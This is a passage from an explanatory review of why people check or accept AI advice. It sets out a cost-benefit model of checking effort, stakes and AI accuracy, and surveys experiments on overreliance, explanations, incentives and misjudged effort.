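As the AI improves from 90% to 98% accuracy, the share of wrong decisions stays at 2%. With these numbers, further checking stops being worth the effort once errors fall to 2% of decisions, however many there were to begin with. The person checking still benefits from the better AI because she saves effort. A hospital that counted only wrong diagnoses would see no improvement until the AI was more than 98% accurate.

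The last row has the same stakes and AI as the first, but she can catch at most a fifth of the AI's errors. Even unlimited effort would lower the share of wrong decisions only from 10% to 8%, so her best choice is to accept everything, just as making no effort was the best choice on the nearly impossible task in the earlier example.

A capable person may catch few of an AI's errors if she has the same information as the AI. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this overlap in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They focus on how much the AI adds to what a person knows, but the same reasoning applies to how much a person's check adds to the AI's advice. A physician who checks a diagnosis by rereading the test results the AI used will probably find that they fit. Her check is worth more if she knows something that isn't in the record, such as how tired the patient looked.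 Amin and colleagues also describe evidence that people tend to treat overlapping sources as independent, so a physician who only rereads the results may take the fit as stronger confirmation than it is.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, presents a model with the same structure, measured in minutes instead of points. Its curve for catching errors comes from the theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. In Lijo's example, a person needs five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it later if she misses it. Checking saves time on average only when more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%.

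Lijo also calculates what happens when the person is wrong about the AI. In the terms of the table, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but she believes it is right 95% of the time. She checks at an intensity of 0.92, which saves her 1.4 points of effort, but she loses 2 points because 4% of her decisions are wrong instead of 2%. If she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, she spends 1.4 points more on effort and gains 1 point from fewer errors. She therefore loses more overall when she believes the AI's error rate is half its true value (0.6 points) than when she believes it is double (0.4 points).

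### What the example leaves out

The cost in the example is linear, so the tenth minute of checking is no more unpleasant than the first. The theory also allows effort to become more costly as it intensifies. If the cost is k² instead of 2k, the best intensities at 90%, 95% and 98% accuracy are 1.33, 0.96 and 0.57, and the shares of wrong decisions are 2.7%, 1.9% and 1.1%. A better AI now leads to fewer errors as well as less effort, and she never stops checking entirely, because the cost of checking rises very slowly at first.

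So the constant 2% depends on the particular curves used. When Lijo replaced his curve for catching errors with two others, the share of errors that got through was no longer constant, and checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. But whatever the shape of that curve, a person who believes that the AI makes fewer errors never has a reason to check more.

The example also leaves out false alarms, in which a person checks correct advice and wrongly rejects it. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, and her checks catch half of its errors but also lead her to replace one in 50 correct answers with a wrong one. In 100 cases, she corrects one error and introduces about two. A more accurate AI gives more correct answers that she may wrongly reject, so false alarms are another reason to accept advice from a very accurate system.

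People sometimes accept advice only in part. A physician estimating the probability that a patient has a disease may move her own estimate part of the way towards the AI's. Amin and colleagues model this blending, in which a person can use the advice badly without fully accepting or rejecting it. The predictions below apply best when a person must choose between distinct answers.

### What the model predicts

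The directions of the main effects do not depend on the exact curves, as long as there are no false alarms.

| Change | Predicted effect on checking | Where it should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More | She could not catch the errors anyway, or the AI is almost never wrong |
| More accurate AI | Less | She has already stopped checking |
| Better chance of catching errors | More | The stakes are too low to justify any check |
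| More effortful checking | Less | She has already stopped checking |
| Higher stakes together with a better chance of catching errors | More than the two separate effects combined | She would check in any case |

In the theory's terms, the second and third rows both concern efficacy, because checking can improve a decision only if the AI is wrong and the person can notice. All of the predictions concern what the person believes, so if an experimenter secretly makes the AI worse, checking should not increase until people notice.

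Someone with nothing to gain from being right should accept all AI advice. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people who accept, verify or discard AI-generated content. Its simulated users give medicine a stakes value of 0.95 and everyday explanations 0.20, and they always accept if every stakes value is set to zero. This follows from the model's equations, so it isn't evidence about real people.

As AI becomes more accurate, employers have to raise the stakes to keep people checking it. With c = 2 and a person who can catch every error, checking is worthwhile only if the stakes are above 100 points when the AI is right 98% of the time, above 200 at 99%, and above 2,000 at 99.9%. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If workers' pay rises in proportion to their accuracy, the expected payment needed to keep them checking grows at least as fast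 as the AI's error rate falls, so a tenfold drop in errors calls for roughly ten times the pay. Under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the payment still grows without limit. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, this matters because modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, and the failures can be expensive.

The interaction between stakes and efficacy depends on the shape of the cost function. At 90% accuracy, doubling the stakes from 50 to 100 raises the best intensity from 0.92 to 1.61 for someone who can catch every error, but leaves it at zero for someone who can catch only a fifth of them. Doubling the stakes again, to 200, adds 0.69 for both. With a linear cost, then, the interaction comes entirely from people who would not check at all at the lower stakes. With a cost of k², it also appears among people who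 already check. The first doubling then adds 0.37 for the person who can catch every error and 0.22 for the person who can catch a fifth.

An experiment in which everyone checks could therefore miss the interaction even if the theory is right. A better test would record whether people check at all and include a condition in which checking is nearly useless, where higher stakes should have almost no effect.

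Lijo tested two of the predictions on an AI model instead of people. The model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the source of any figure. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client lost 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, but 96% of the time it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. When 30% of briefs contained errors but the instructions gave a rate of 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

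These results match the predicted directions, but the instructions stated the costs, and the reviewer's notes often included the calculation. The results show that the model can do this calculation when given the costs, which there was little reason to doubt. People have to work out their own costs, usually without noticing that they are doing so.

### Acceptance that is reasonable in advance

Even the best policy leads to some overreliance, as it does in 2% of cases for the person with the 98% accurate AI. Biswas proposes a separate measure, regret, which is the value a person loses compared with the best choice given the true probabilities. If the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting is the best option, someone who always accepts has zero regret. Her overreliance score is still 0.15, because she loses half a point when the AI is partly right and a full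 point when it is wrong.

Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by its results. Two loan applications may be identical, and the AI may predict that both applicants will repay. If one defaults, grading by results makes following the advice appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although no lender could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

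That standard is an improvement, but it ignores effort. Each standard leads to a different judgment of a radiologist who is right 90% of the time and accepts advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time.

| Standard | Is she overrelying? |
|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | Yes, in the 15% of cases where the AI is wrong |
| Who was more likely to be right | Yes, in every case |
| Expected value after effort | No |

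Guo and colleagues' method has the same limit as the second standard. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who already has both answers and no further work to do. They then divide the value participants lose into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely, and one from following it in the wrong cases. Someone who skips a check because it isn't worth the effort will seem to have lost value by failing to tell good advice from bad.

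Only the third standard can show whether someone chose badly by her own values, and it requires knowing her effort cost. Experimenters will therefore keep counting how many wrong recommendations people accept. This count is a good measure of harm but a poor measure of irrationality. It is more informative when compared between conditions, such as high and low stakes with the same AI, than on its own.

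### The user's costs and other people's

A choice that is reasonable for the radiologist may be bad for her patient, who bears most of the harm from a missed tumor and none of the effort of looking for it. Suppose she loses 100 points when a decision is wrong, as in the table, and other people lose 900. With a 98% accurate AI, her own best choice is not to check. If she counted everyone's losses, the stakes would be 1,000, the best checking intensity would be 2.3, and wrong decisions would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Checking at that intensity would leave her 2.8 points worse off per case and everyone else 16.2 points better off.

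Huang and colleagues build this conflict into their model by giving the worker and her institution separate payoffs. In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of her effort. They find that an institution can be worse off after introducing AI even when every worker understands the system perfectly and acts sensibly. A more accurate AI can make this worse, because people who are bad at catching errors may then stop doing the work themselves. Even a small improvement in a worker's ability to catch errors can do harm if it leads her to start using the AI before she can check it well enough.

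To show how real data would fit the model, they use the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, taking about two-thirds as long as without it. The clinician seems to have given up a little accuracy to save a lot of effort, as in the radiologist example, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

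By the model's estimate, the clinician spent about nine-tenths of the remaining time on checking but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer in every case, which nobody observed. If the estimate is roughly right, the clinician was already making enough effort, and an easier way to spot the errors would have helped more than a larger reward for accuracy.

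## Experiments that vary the difficulty of checking and the payoff

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes in the first sustained test of predictions like these, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier researchers had expected people to catch more of an AI's errors if it explained its answers, but in most experiments the explanations either made no difference to overreliance or increased it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations were too much work to check. They reasoned that explanations should help when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

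### The maze task

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 crowdworkers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the starting point. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 cells on each side. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and exactly 80% of its suggestions were right. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had little reason to defer to the AI as the better solver.

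Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed path drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake. Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they were right. In the main part they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

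In most of the studies, participants earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, so they had no financial reason to check anything. Any checking they did came from other motives, such as wanting to be right.

### Larger mazes

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only suggestions, and the other half also saw highlighted paths. Some in each group solved small and medium mazes, and the rest solved large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would make no difference in small mazes, which are easy to solve anyway, and would reduce overreliance in medium and large ones.

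The table gives their main results on overreliance, including those from two later studies. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference (95% interval) | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze vs small maze, suggestion only | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | Yes |
| Suggestion only vs highlighted path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | Yes |
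| Suggestion only vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | No |
| Suggestion only vs highlighted path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Yes |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | Yes |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | Yes |
| $0.01 bonus vs $0.50 bonus | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | Yes |

The paper doesn't state the units, but they appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it.

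The evidence from the small mazes is weaker than the "yes" suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference and found none, but the interval is wide enough to include the effect they found in large mazes. In the medium mazes, where they predicted a difference, the estimate was in the right direction but could have been due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the highlights to save much work.

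Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected highlighted paths to matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, but they found no sign of this in the large mazes (0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49). They did find this pattern in the medium mazes, but that analysis was unplanned.

### Explanations that are harder or easier to follow

In Study 2, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave another 170 people the path in words ("left, up, right, up…") beside the maze. The words described the same route as the highlights, but participants had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw highlighted paths, and about as many as people who got no explanation. So merely having an explanation did not seem to make people trust the AI more.

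Study 3 made the errors more obvious. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it turned blue after crossing the wall. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion, but this group had only 15 people, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. The path that stopped at the wall, which 16 people saw, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but not clearly compared with an ordinary highlighted path.

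The blue path may have worked as a warning rather than an explanation. Participants had practised with feedback, so they could have learned that blue meant "wrong" and stopped looking at the maze. A real AI that could mark its own errors this reliably would need little human checking.

Both studies also compared the new participants with people from earlier studies instead of assigning everyone at random, so differences in who was recruited could have affected the results.

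### Bonuses for correct answers

Study 4 varied the payoff. The 114 participants solved large mazes, half of them with highlighted paths, and each person earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Highlighted paths again reduced overreliance, by more than the fifty-fold increase in the bonus did (2.47 compared with 0.93).

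The cost-benefit model also predicts that a bonus will have a larger effect when errors are easier to catch. Study 4 had the right conditions to test this, but Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the explanation separately, so their results don't show whether each made the other more effective.

### The price of an explanation

In Study 5, 76 people repeatedly chose between two offers. They could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and an explanation for a smaller amount, initially 50. The smaller amount was meant to rise when they turned it down and fall when they accepted it, until they had no preference between the offers. The credits they were willing to give up measured how much they valued the explanation.

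People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they gave up 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one (interval 10 to 28). Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted both differences. Nineteen credits were worth only about two cents.

They take these prices as evidence that people weigh costs against benefits when deciding how to use an AI. The prices are harder to interpret as a measure of effort alone, because participants earned bonuses for correct answers and may have paid for a better chance of being right as well as for less work.

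### What the maze studies leave open

Most of these manipulations changed effort and efficacy together, so the results can't separate their effects. A larger maze takes more effort to solve and also makes a person more likely to fail. A highlighted path reduces the work and makes the error easier to see.

Study 2 comes closest to varying effort alone, because a patient reader could find the same error in the written path as in the highlighted one. Some readers may still have lost their place, so effort may not have been the only difference.

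Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants how difficult the task was but did not measure how much effort they made. An earlier version of the experiment used questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy condition and five in the hard one. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped with far fewer participants than planned. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words, so the researchers concluded that five paragraphs were not much harder than one. That is plausible, but they could not confirm it without a separate measure of effort.

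Unlike most problems people bring to an AI, mazes also have everything needed to check the answer on the screen. The explanations were truthful and always showed exactly where the AI went wrong, whereas a language model can give a convincing argument for a false answer.

Using crowdworkers is a common limitation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. The maze studies did not use the two-step procedure common in those experiments, so participants could still save effort by accepting the suggestion.

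### Easier checking with language models

More recent experiments with language models are consistent with the maze results when the interface makes evidence easier to reach, but often contradict them when it only adds more model-written text.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They asked 162 people to judge answers that a language model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the whole article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation by a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

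| Material for checking | Seconds per answer | Workload (0–20) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 11.6 | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 9.7 | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 9.5 | 60% | 2% |

The paragraphs and the explanation reduced workload by about the same amount, so if only the effort of checking mattered, the two groups should have done about equally well. But people with the explanation accepted far more wrong answers. The paragraphs gave people evidence, whereas the explanation usually gave reasons to accept the answer. Participants in the third group had also read that a different AI would check each answer, so they may have thought the checking had already been done. Without access to the article, they could not have checked the explanation against it.

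The experiment is better evidence of how well people check than of whether they check at all, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have opened the material. The exclusion may have removed people who would check three paragraphs but not a whole article, and those are exactly the people the theory is about.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Some of the model's responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both, and the experiment recorded who opened the links. Participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers when they saw neither an explanation nor links. Links alone reduced this to 68.2%, while an explanation alone raised it to 82.8%.

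Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time links were available. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question and were right more often when the model was wrong (37.0% compared with 24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because those who clicked were more careful people. They received a flat $3.75, which gave them little reason to spend an extra minute on a question.

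Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions resemble the maze paths that visibly crossed a wall, although people still accepted most of these answers. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

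Evidence doesn't help much if the interface makes it laborious to use. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that matched each claim in a model's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text in much the same way. The paper attributes the similar editing to time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface.

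An interface can also change how useful a check seems without making the check easier. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some people saw a display of the model's uncertainty about individual relations in its answer. They clicked links in 20.4% of cases when the model was wrong and 11.8% when it was right. Click rates showed no such difference among people who saw no uncertainty display. This fits the theory's claim that people put effort where they expect it to help. The study also recorded checking directly instead of inferring it from the final answer.

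### The form of an explanation

The written paths in the maze studies were harder to follow than the highlighted ones, but with ordinary prose it is less obvious which version takes more effort. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge a language model's answers to reasoning questions. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people recognised a wrong answer 25% of the time with a short explanation, 54% with a medium-length one and 31% with a long one.

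Only seven answers in this experiment were wrong, and the length of an explanation depended on the question, so the questions with medium-length explanations may have had errors that were easier to spot. The experiment therefore can't establish that short explanations give people too little to check or that long ones give them too much to read, though both are possible.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, kept the questions the same and varied how the model's reasoning appeared. They showed 50 people six formats and planted errors in some of them. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but found errors better in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms and made participants highly trusting and reluctant to check.

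This complicates the results on how much people pay for explanations. In the mazes, people paid more for the format that helped them catch errors, but with a language model's reasoning, people's preferences apparently predict poorly what helps them.

### Higher stakes with language models and other AI

Experimenters have studied payoffs less than explanations. Holstein and colleagues describe the effect of incentives on decisions with AI advice as largely unexplored. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one interviewee reported being more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact.

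*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In three experiments with about 800 people each, some participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake.

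In the first two of these experiments, participants could ask for the model's advice. When money was at stake, they asked for it on fewer questions, on average 4.93 instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the other. The share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share rose from 7% to 14% when money was at stake.

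These effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small compared with the effect of access to the AI. People without access answered between 27% and 33% of the questions correctly, so even with money at stake, access to bad advice cut correct answers by roughly half. (Marcoccia and colleagues note that incentives also did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice in a study by Shaw and Nave.) The stakes were low in absolute terms, and participants had no particular reason to think the model was usually wrong. The experiments also didn't record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere.

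Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite effect. He had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, with advice from an image classifier that was right in 70% of cases. Some participants read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. Others read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50 if they were accurate enough. The second group took longer to decide but accepted more of the wrong advice.

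The extra time is consistent with the theory, but the simple cost-benefit model does not predict the extra overreliance. The larger bonus did not reward blind acceptance either, because following the classifier every time would have given 70% accuracy, below the bonus's 75% cutoff.

Johnson suggests that people under pressure doubted themselves and deferred to the AI because the pictures were hard to judge. The experiment was small, though. Both groups also rated the task as equally important, so the second group may not have felt that more was at stake.

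## How people misjudge the effort and usefulness of checking

If Johnson is right, his participants deferred to the classifier because of what they believed about their own ability. Beliefs matter just as much for the other inputs to the cost-benefit model, because a person has to decide whether to check before she knows how much work the check will take, whether there is an error, or whether she would notice one.

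In the worked example on how much to check, the best intensity was ln[S × (1 − p) × e / c], where S is the stakes, p is the AI's accuracy, e is the share of errors the person could catch and c is the effort that checking takes. Someone who believed the AI made half as many errors as it did checked at an intensity of 0.92 instead of 1.61, and 4% of her decisions were wrong instead of 2%. She would check the same amount if she believed checking was twice as laborious as it is, or that she could catch only half the errors she could, because each belief halves the number inside the brackets. An observer who sees only how much she checks can't tell which belief is responsible.

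### Predicted and actual savings from AI

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared people's expectations of AI with what happened when people used it. They ran three studies with 2,691 people in the United States and registered their plans in advance. People could do each task alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling error or writing a thank-you message. Each task had an easier and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five.

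In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks and could consult a chatbot on the same page. They used it for 47% of the tasks. People in a separate group, who only said how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% used it.

In the second study, 600 people made predictions about the tasks, and 1,001 did them. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned the people who did the tasks to work alone or use the chatbot. Effort is on a 7-point scale.

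| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their working time without AI well, but with AI they took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. On the easier versions, people with AI were about 10 seconds slower than people without it. People correctly predicted how little effort the task would take with AI, but they overestimated the effort of working alone.

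Yu and colleagues describe much of this AI use as inefficient. They are right about time, but the AI reduced effort ratings by about a quarter, and the theory counts effort as a drawback. Someone who dislikes mental arithmetic may reasonably hand over a sum even if it takes a few seconds longer. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 compared with 1.99), but they may have used it for the tasks they found hardest. The second study is better evidence because it used random assignment.

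Yu and colleagues compared group averages and did not match each person's predictions with her own results, so the studies show an average bias and not how far any one person was wrong. Participants also had no financial incentive to do well. The first study counted anyone who wrote a prompt as using AI, including people who only wanted to confirm an answer of their own. (The third study examined whether using AI once makes people more likely to use it again.)

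### What carries over to checking

These studies concern the choice to use AI, which people make before there is any answer to check. Their most relevant result is that people overestimate the effort of doing a task themselves. This matters for checking because it often involves doing part of the task. A person checks a sum by adding the numbers, so if she expects adding to be harder than it is, she will also overestimate the effort of checking. The result applies less to other checks, such as comparing an answer with a highlighted sentence in a source.

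Even if the bias carries over, it may not matter much. The predicted effort of working alone was 13% above the actual rating. If people overrated the effort of checking by 13% in the worked example, wrong decisions would rise only from 2% to about 2.3%. This comparison is rough because ratings on a 7-point scale don't measure amounts of effort exactly. The bias could matter more for someone who thinks a check is barely worth making, since a small increase in the expected effort might lead her to skip it.

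The misjudgment of time was much larger, but its relevance is less certain. People seem to have overlooked the work around the AI's answer, such as writing the prompt. They may also overlook checking when they plan their work, and so leave no time for it, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks.

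Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. An additional point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with 30% higher odds, and a point of confidence in evaluating the output with 36% higher odds, though the evidence for these two results is weaker (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046). The cost-benefit model predicts the direction of all three results. General trust in AI made no difference once Lee and colleagues accounted for these ratings, so beliefs about the particular task seem to matter more than attitudes to the technology.

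The survey can't show that confidence changes behavior, though. Someone who never checks will rarely find a mistake, so a lack of checking could also produce confidence in the AI. Participants reported their thinking from memory. Lee and colleagues also counted more than checking as "critical thinking", including setting a clear goal and improving a prompt.

Perceived efficacy also came up in the participants' written answers, where fifty-eight people described obstacles to inspecting the AI's response, such as not knowing enough about the subject. One wrote that with translations and math problems it was hard to tell whether the answer was right. Others doubted their ability to check grammar or write a legal letter, and accepted the AI's text by default.

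Seventy-two people had trouble improving a response even when they could see its limitations. One got negative feedback from colleagues on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but didn't know how to improve it. As in Biswas's equation, someone who can't produce a better answer has less reason to look for faults in the one she has.

### Confidence on harder problems

People become less sure that they can verify an answer as problems get harder. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

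Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, 82.4% of people believed their solution was correct, and 68.6% thought they could prove it. Because nobody can prove a wrong solution correct, perceived efficacy was too high by at least 21 points, though it was lower than confidence in the answer.

This evidence is weak because each survey had only 21 to 36 participants and no comparison group. With 23 participants, one person's answer changes a percentage by more than four points. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, an earlier paper on the third survey alone, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) put the largest gap between belief and accuracy at 80.8 points, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

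Difficulty may also affect when people stop checking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes research by Ackerman in which people solving reasoning problems accepted answers they were less confident in as they spent longer on a problem. If people treat checking the same way, they may give up on a long check while still unsure whether the answer is right.

### When low confidence is accurate

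A physician who doubts she can catch an AI's mistakes may be right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system and physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system was right in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

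If a physician is right in 36% of the complex cases and her successes are independent of the system's, she will be right when the system is wrong in about 6% of cases, and wrong when it is right in about 53%. If she replaced its diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed, she would lose nearly nine correct diagnoses for each wrong one she fixed. The ratio would be worse if the same cases were hard for both.

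Checking may work better than this calculation suggests, because a physician can sometimes recognise a correct diagnosis that she would not have thought of. The study measured how well physicians solved cases, not how well they checked the system's answers. It also left out teams of specialists, who might have done better.

Encouraging people to have more faith in their own reasoning could do harm. In the worked example, someone who could catch at most a fifth of the AI's errors did best to accept all of its advice. If she believed she could catch all of the errors, she would spend 3.2 points of effort to gain 1.6 points from better decisions.

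A physician's effort can still be useful if, as in Amin and colleagues' model, she directs it at what she knows and the AI doesn't. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the physician and the AI both started with a short summary of the case and could learn more only by asking another AI model, which revealed findings on request. This made the contest fair but removed an advantage that physicians have in practice. A physician on a ward can see the patient, may have treated him for years, and can find out that he stopped taking a drug still on his medication list.

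Suppose a quarter of the system's errors came from a wrong or missing fact of this kind. By fixing or supplying those facts, she could correct the diagnosis in about 4% of all cases without being a better diagnostician than the system.

### Three mistakes with different remedies

A person may check too little because she overestimates the effort, underestimates her own ability or overrates the AI. An experimenter could tell these mistakes apart by asking her to estimate all three beforehand and then requiring her to check some answers, including a few with planted errors. The remedies in the table follow from the model, but none of the studies above tested them.

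| Mistake | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating the effort of checking | She predicts more effort than she reports after a required check | Let her try a few checks and show her how long they took |
| Underrating her own ability | She catches more planted errors than she expected to | Show her how many errors she catches when she checks |
| Overrating the AI | She expects it to be right more often than it is | Tell her its error rate on cases like the one in front of her |

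A remedy may achieve nothing if it doesn't address a person's reason for not checking. A lawyer may already know that an AI often invents citations, but not check them because she expects each one to take an hour. Another warning about invented citations won't make her check more. If looking up a citation really does take an hour, her estimate is right, and only an easier way to check would help.

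Good results alone may not correct people's doubts about their own ability. Stolicyn and colleagues note that people can both succeed and fail and still believe that their effort doesn't affect the outcome. A physician who hears only that 90% of her final diagnoses were right doesn't learn whether checking helped. She would learn more from comparing cases she checked with similar cases she didn't.

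Lee and colleagues found the strongest association for confidence in the AI. But they did not measure how well the AI performed on the participants' tasks, so some of that confidence may have been justified, and it may not be the best place to start.

Mistakes can also cancel out. In the worked example, suppose a person believes that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, rather than the true 10%, and that checking takes twice as much effort as it does. She still checks at the best intensity, 1.61, because overestimating the error rate doubles the number in the brackets and overestimating the effort halves it. If her employer corrects only her belief about the error rate, her checking falls to 0.92, and her share of wrong decisions doubles from 2% to 4%.

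## Fluent AI answers as a sign that checking is unnecessary

A person who has never measured an AI's error rate still has to estimate it, often with little to go on except the answer in front of her. Language models write clear, grammatical answers that are easy to read. Psychologists call ease of reading or understanding "processing fluency", and many think people treat it as a sign that what they are reading is true.

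If so, a well-written answer could discourage checking because being easy to read makes it feel right. The reader then thinks an error is less likely and expects less value from checking. In the worked example, someone with a 90% accurate AI did best to check at an intensity of 1.61, which left 2% of her decisions wrong. If good writing convinces her that the AI is right 98% of the time, not checking at all will seem best to her, and 10% of her decisions will be wrong.

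The mistake is hard to correct because all of this happens before she has checked anything. People exert more control when monitoring detects a sign of trouble, such as a conflict between two possible answers. If she doesn't already have a different answer in mind, a fluent wrong answer creates no conflict, so she may have no reason to do the checking that might reveal the error.

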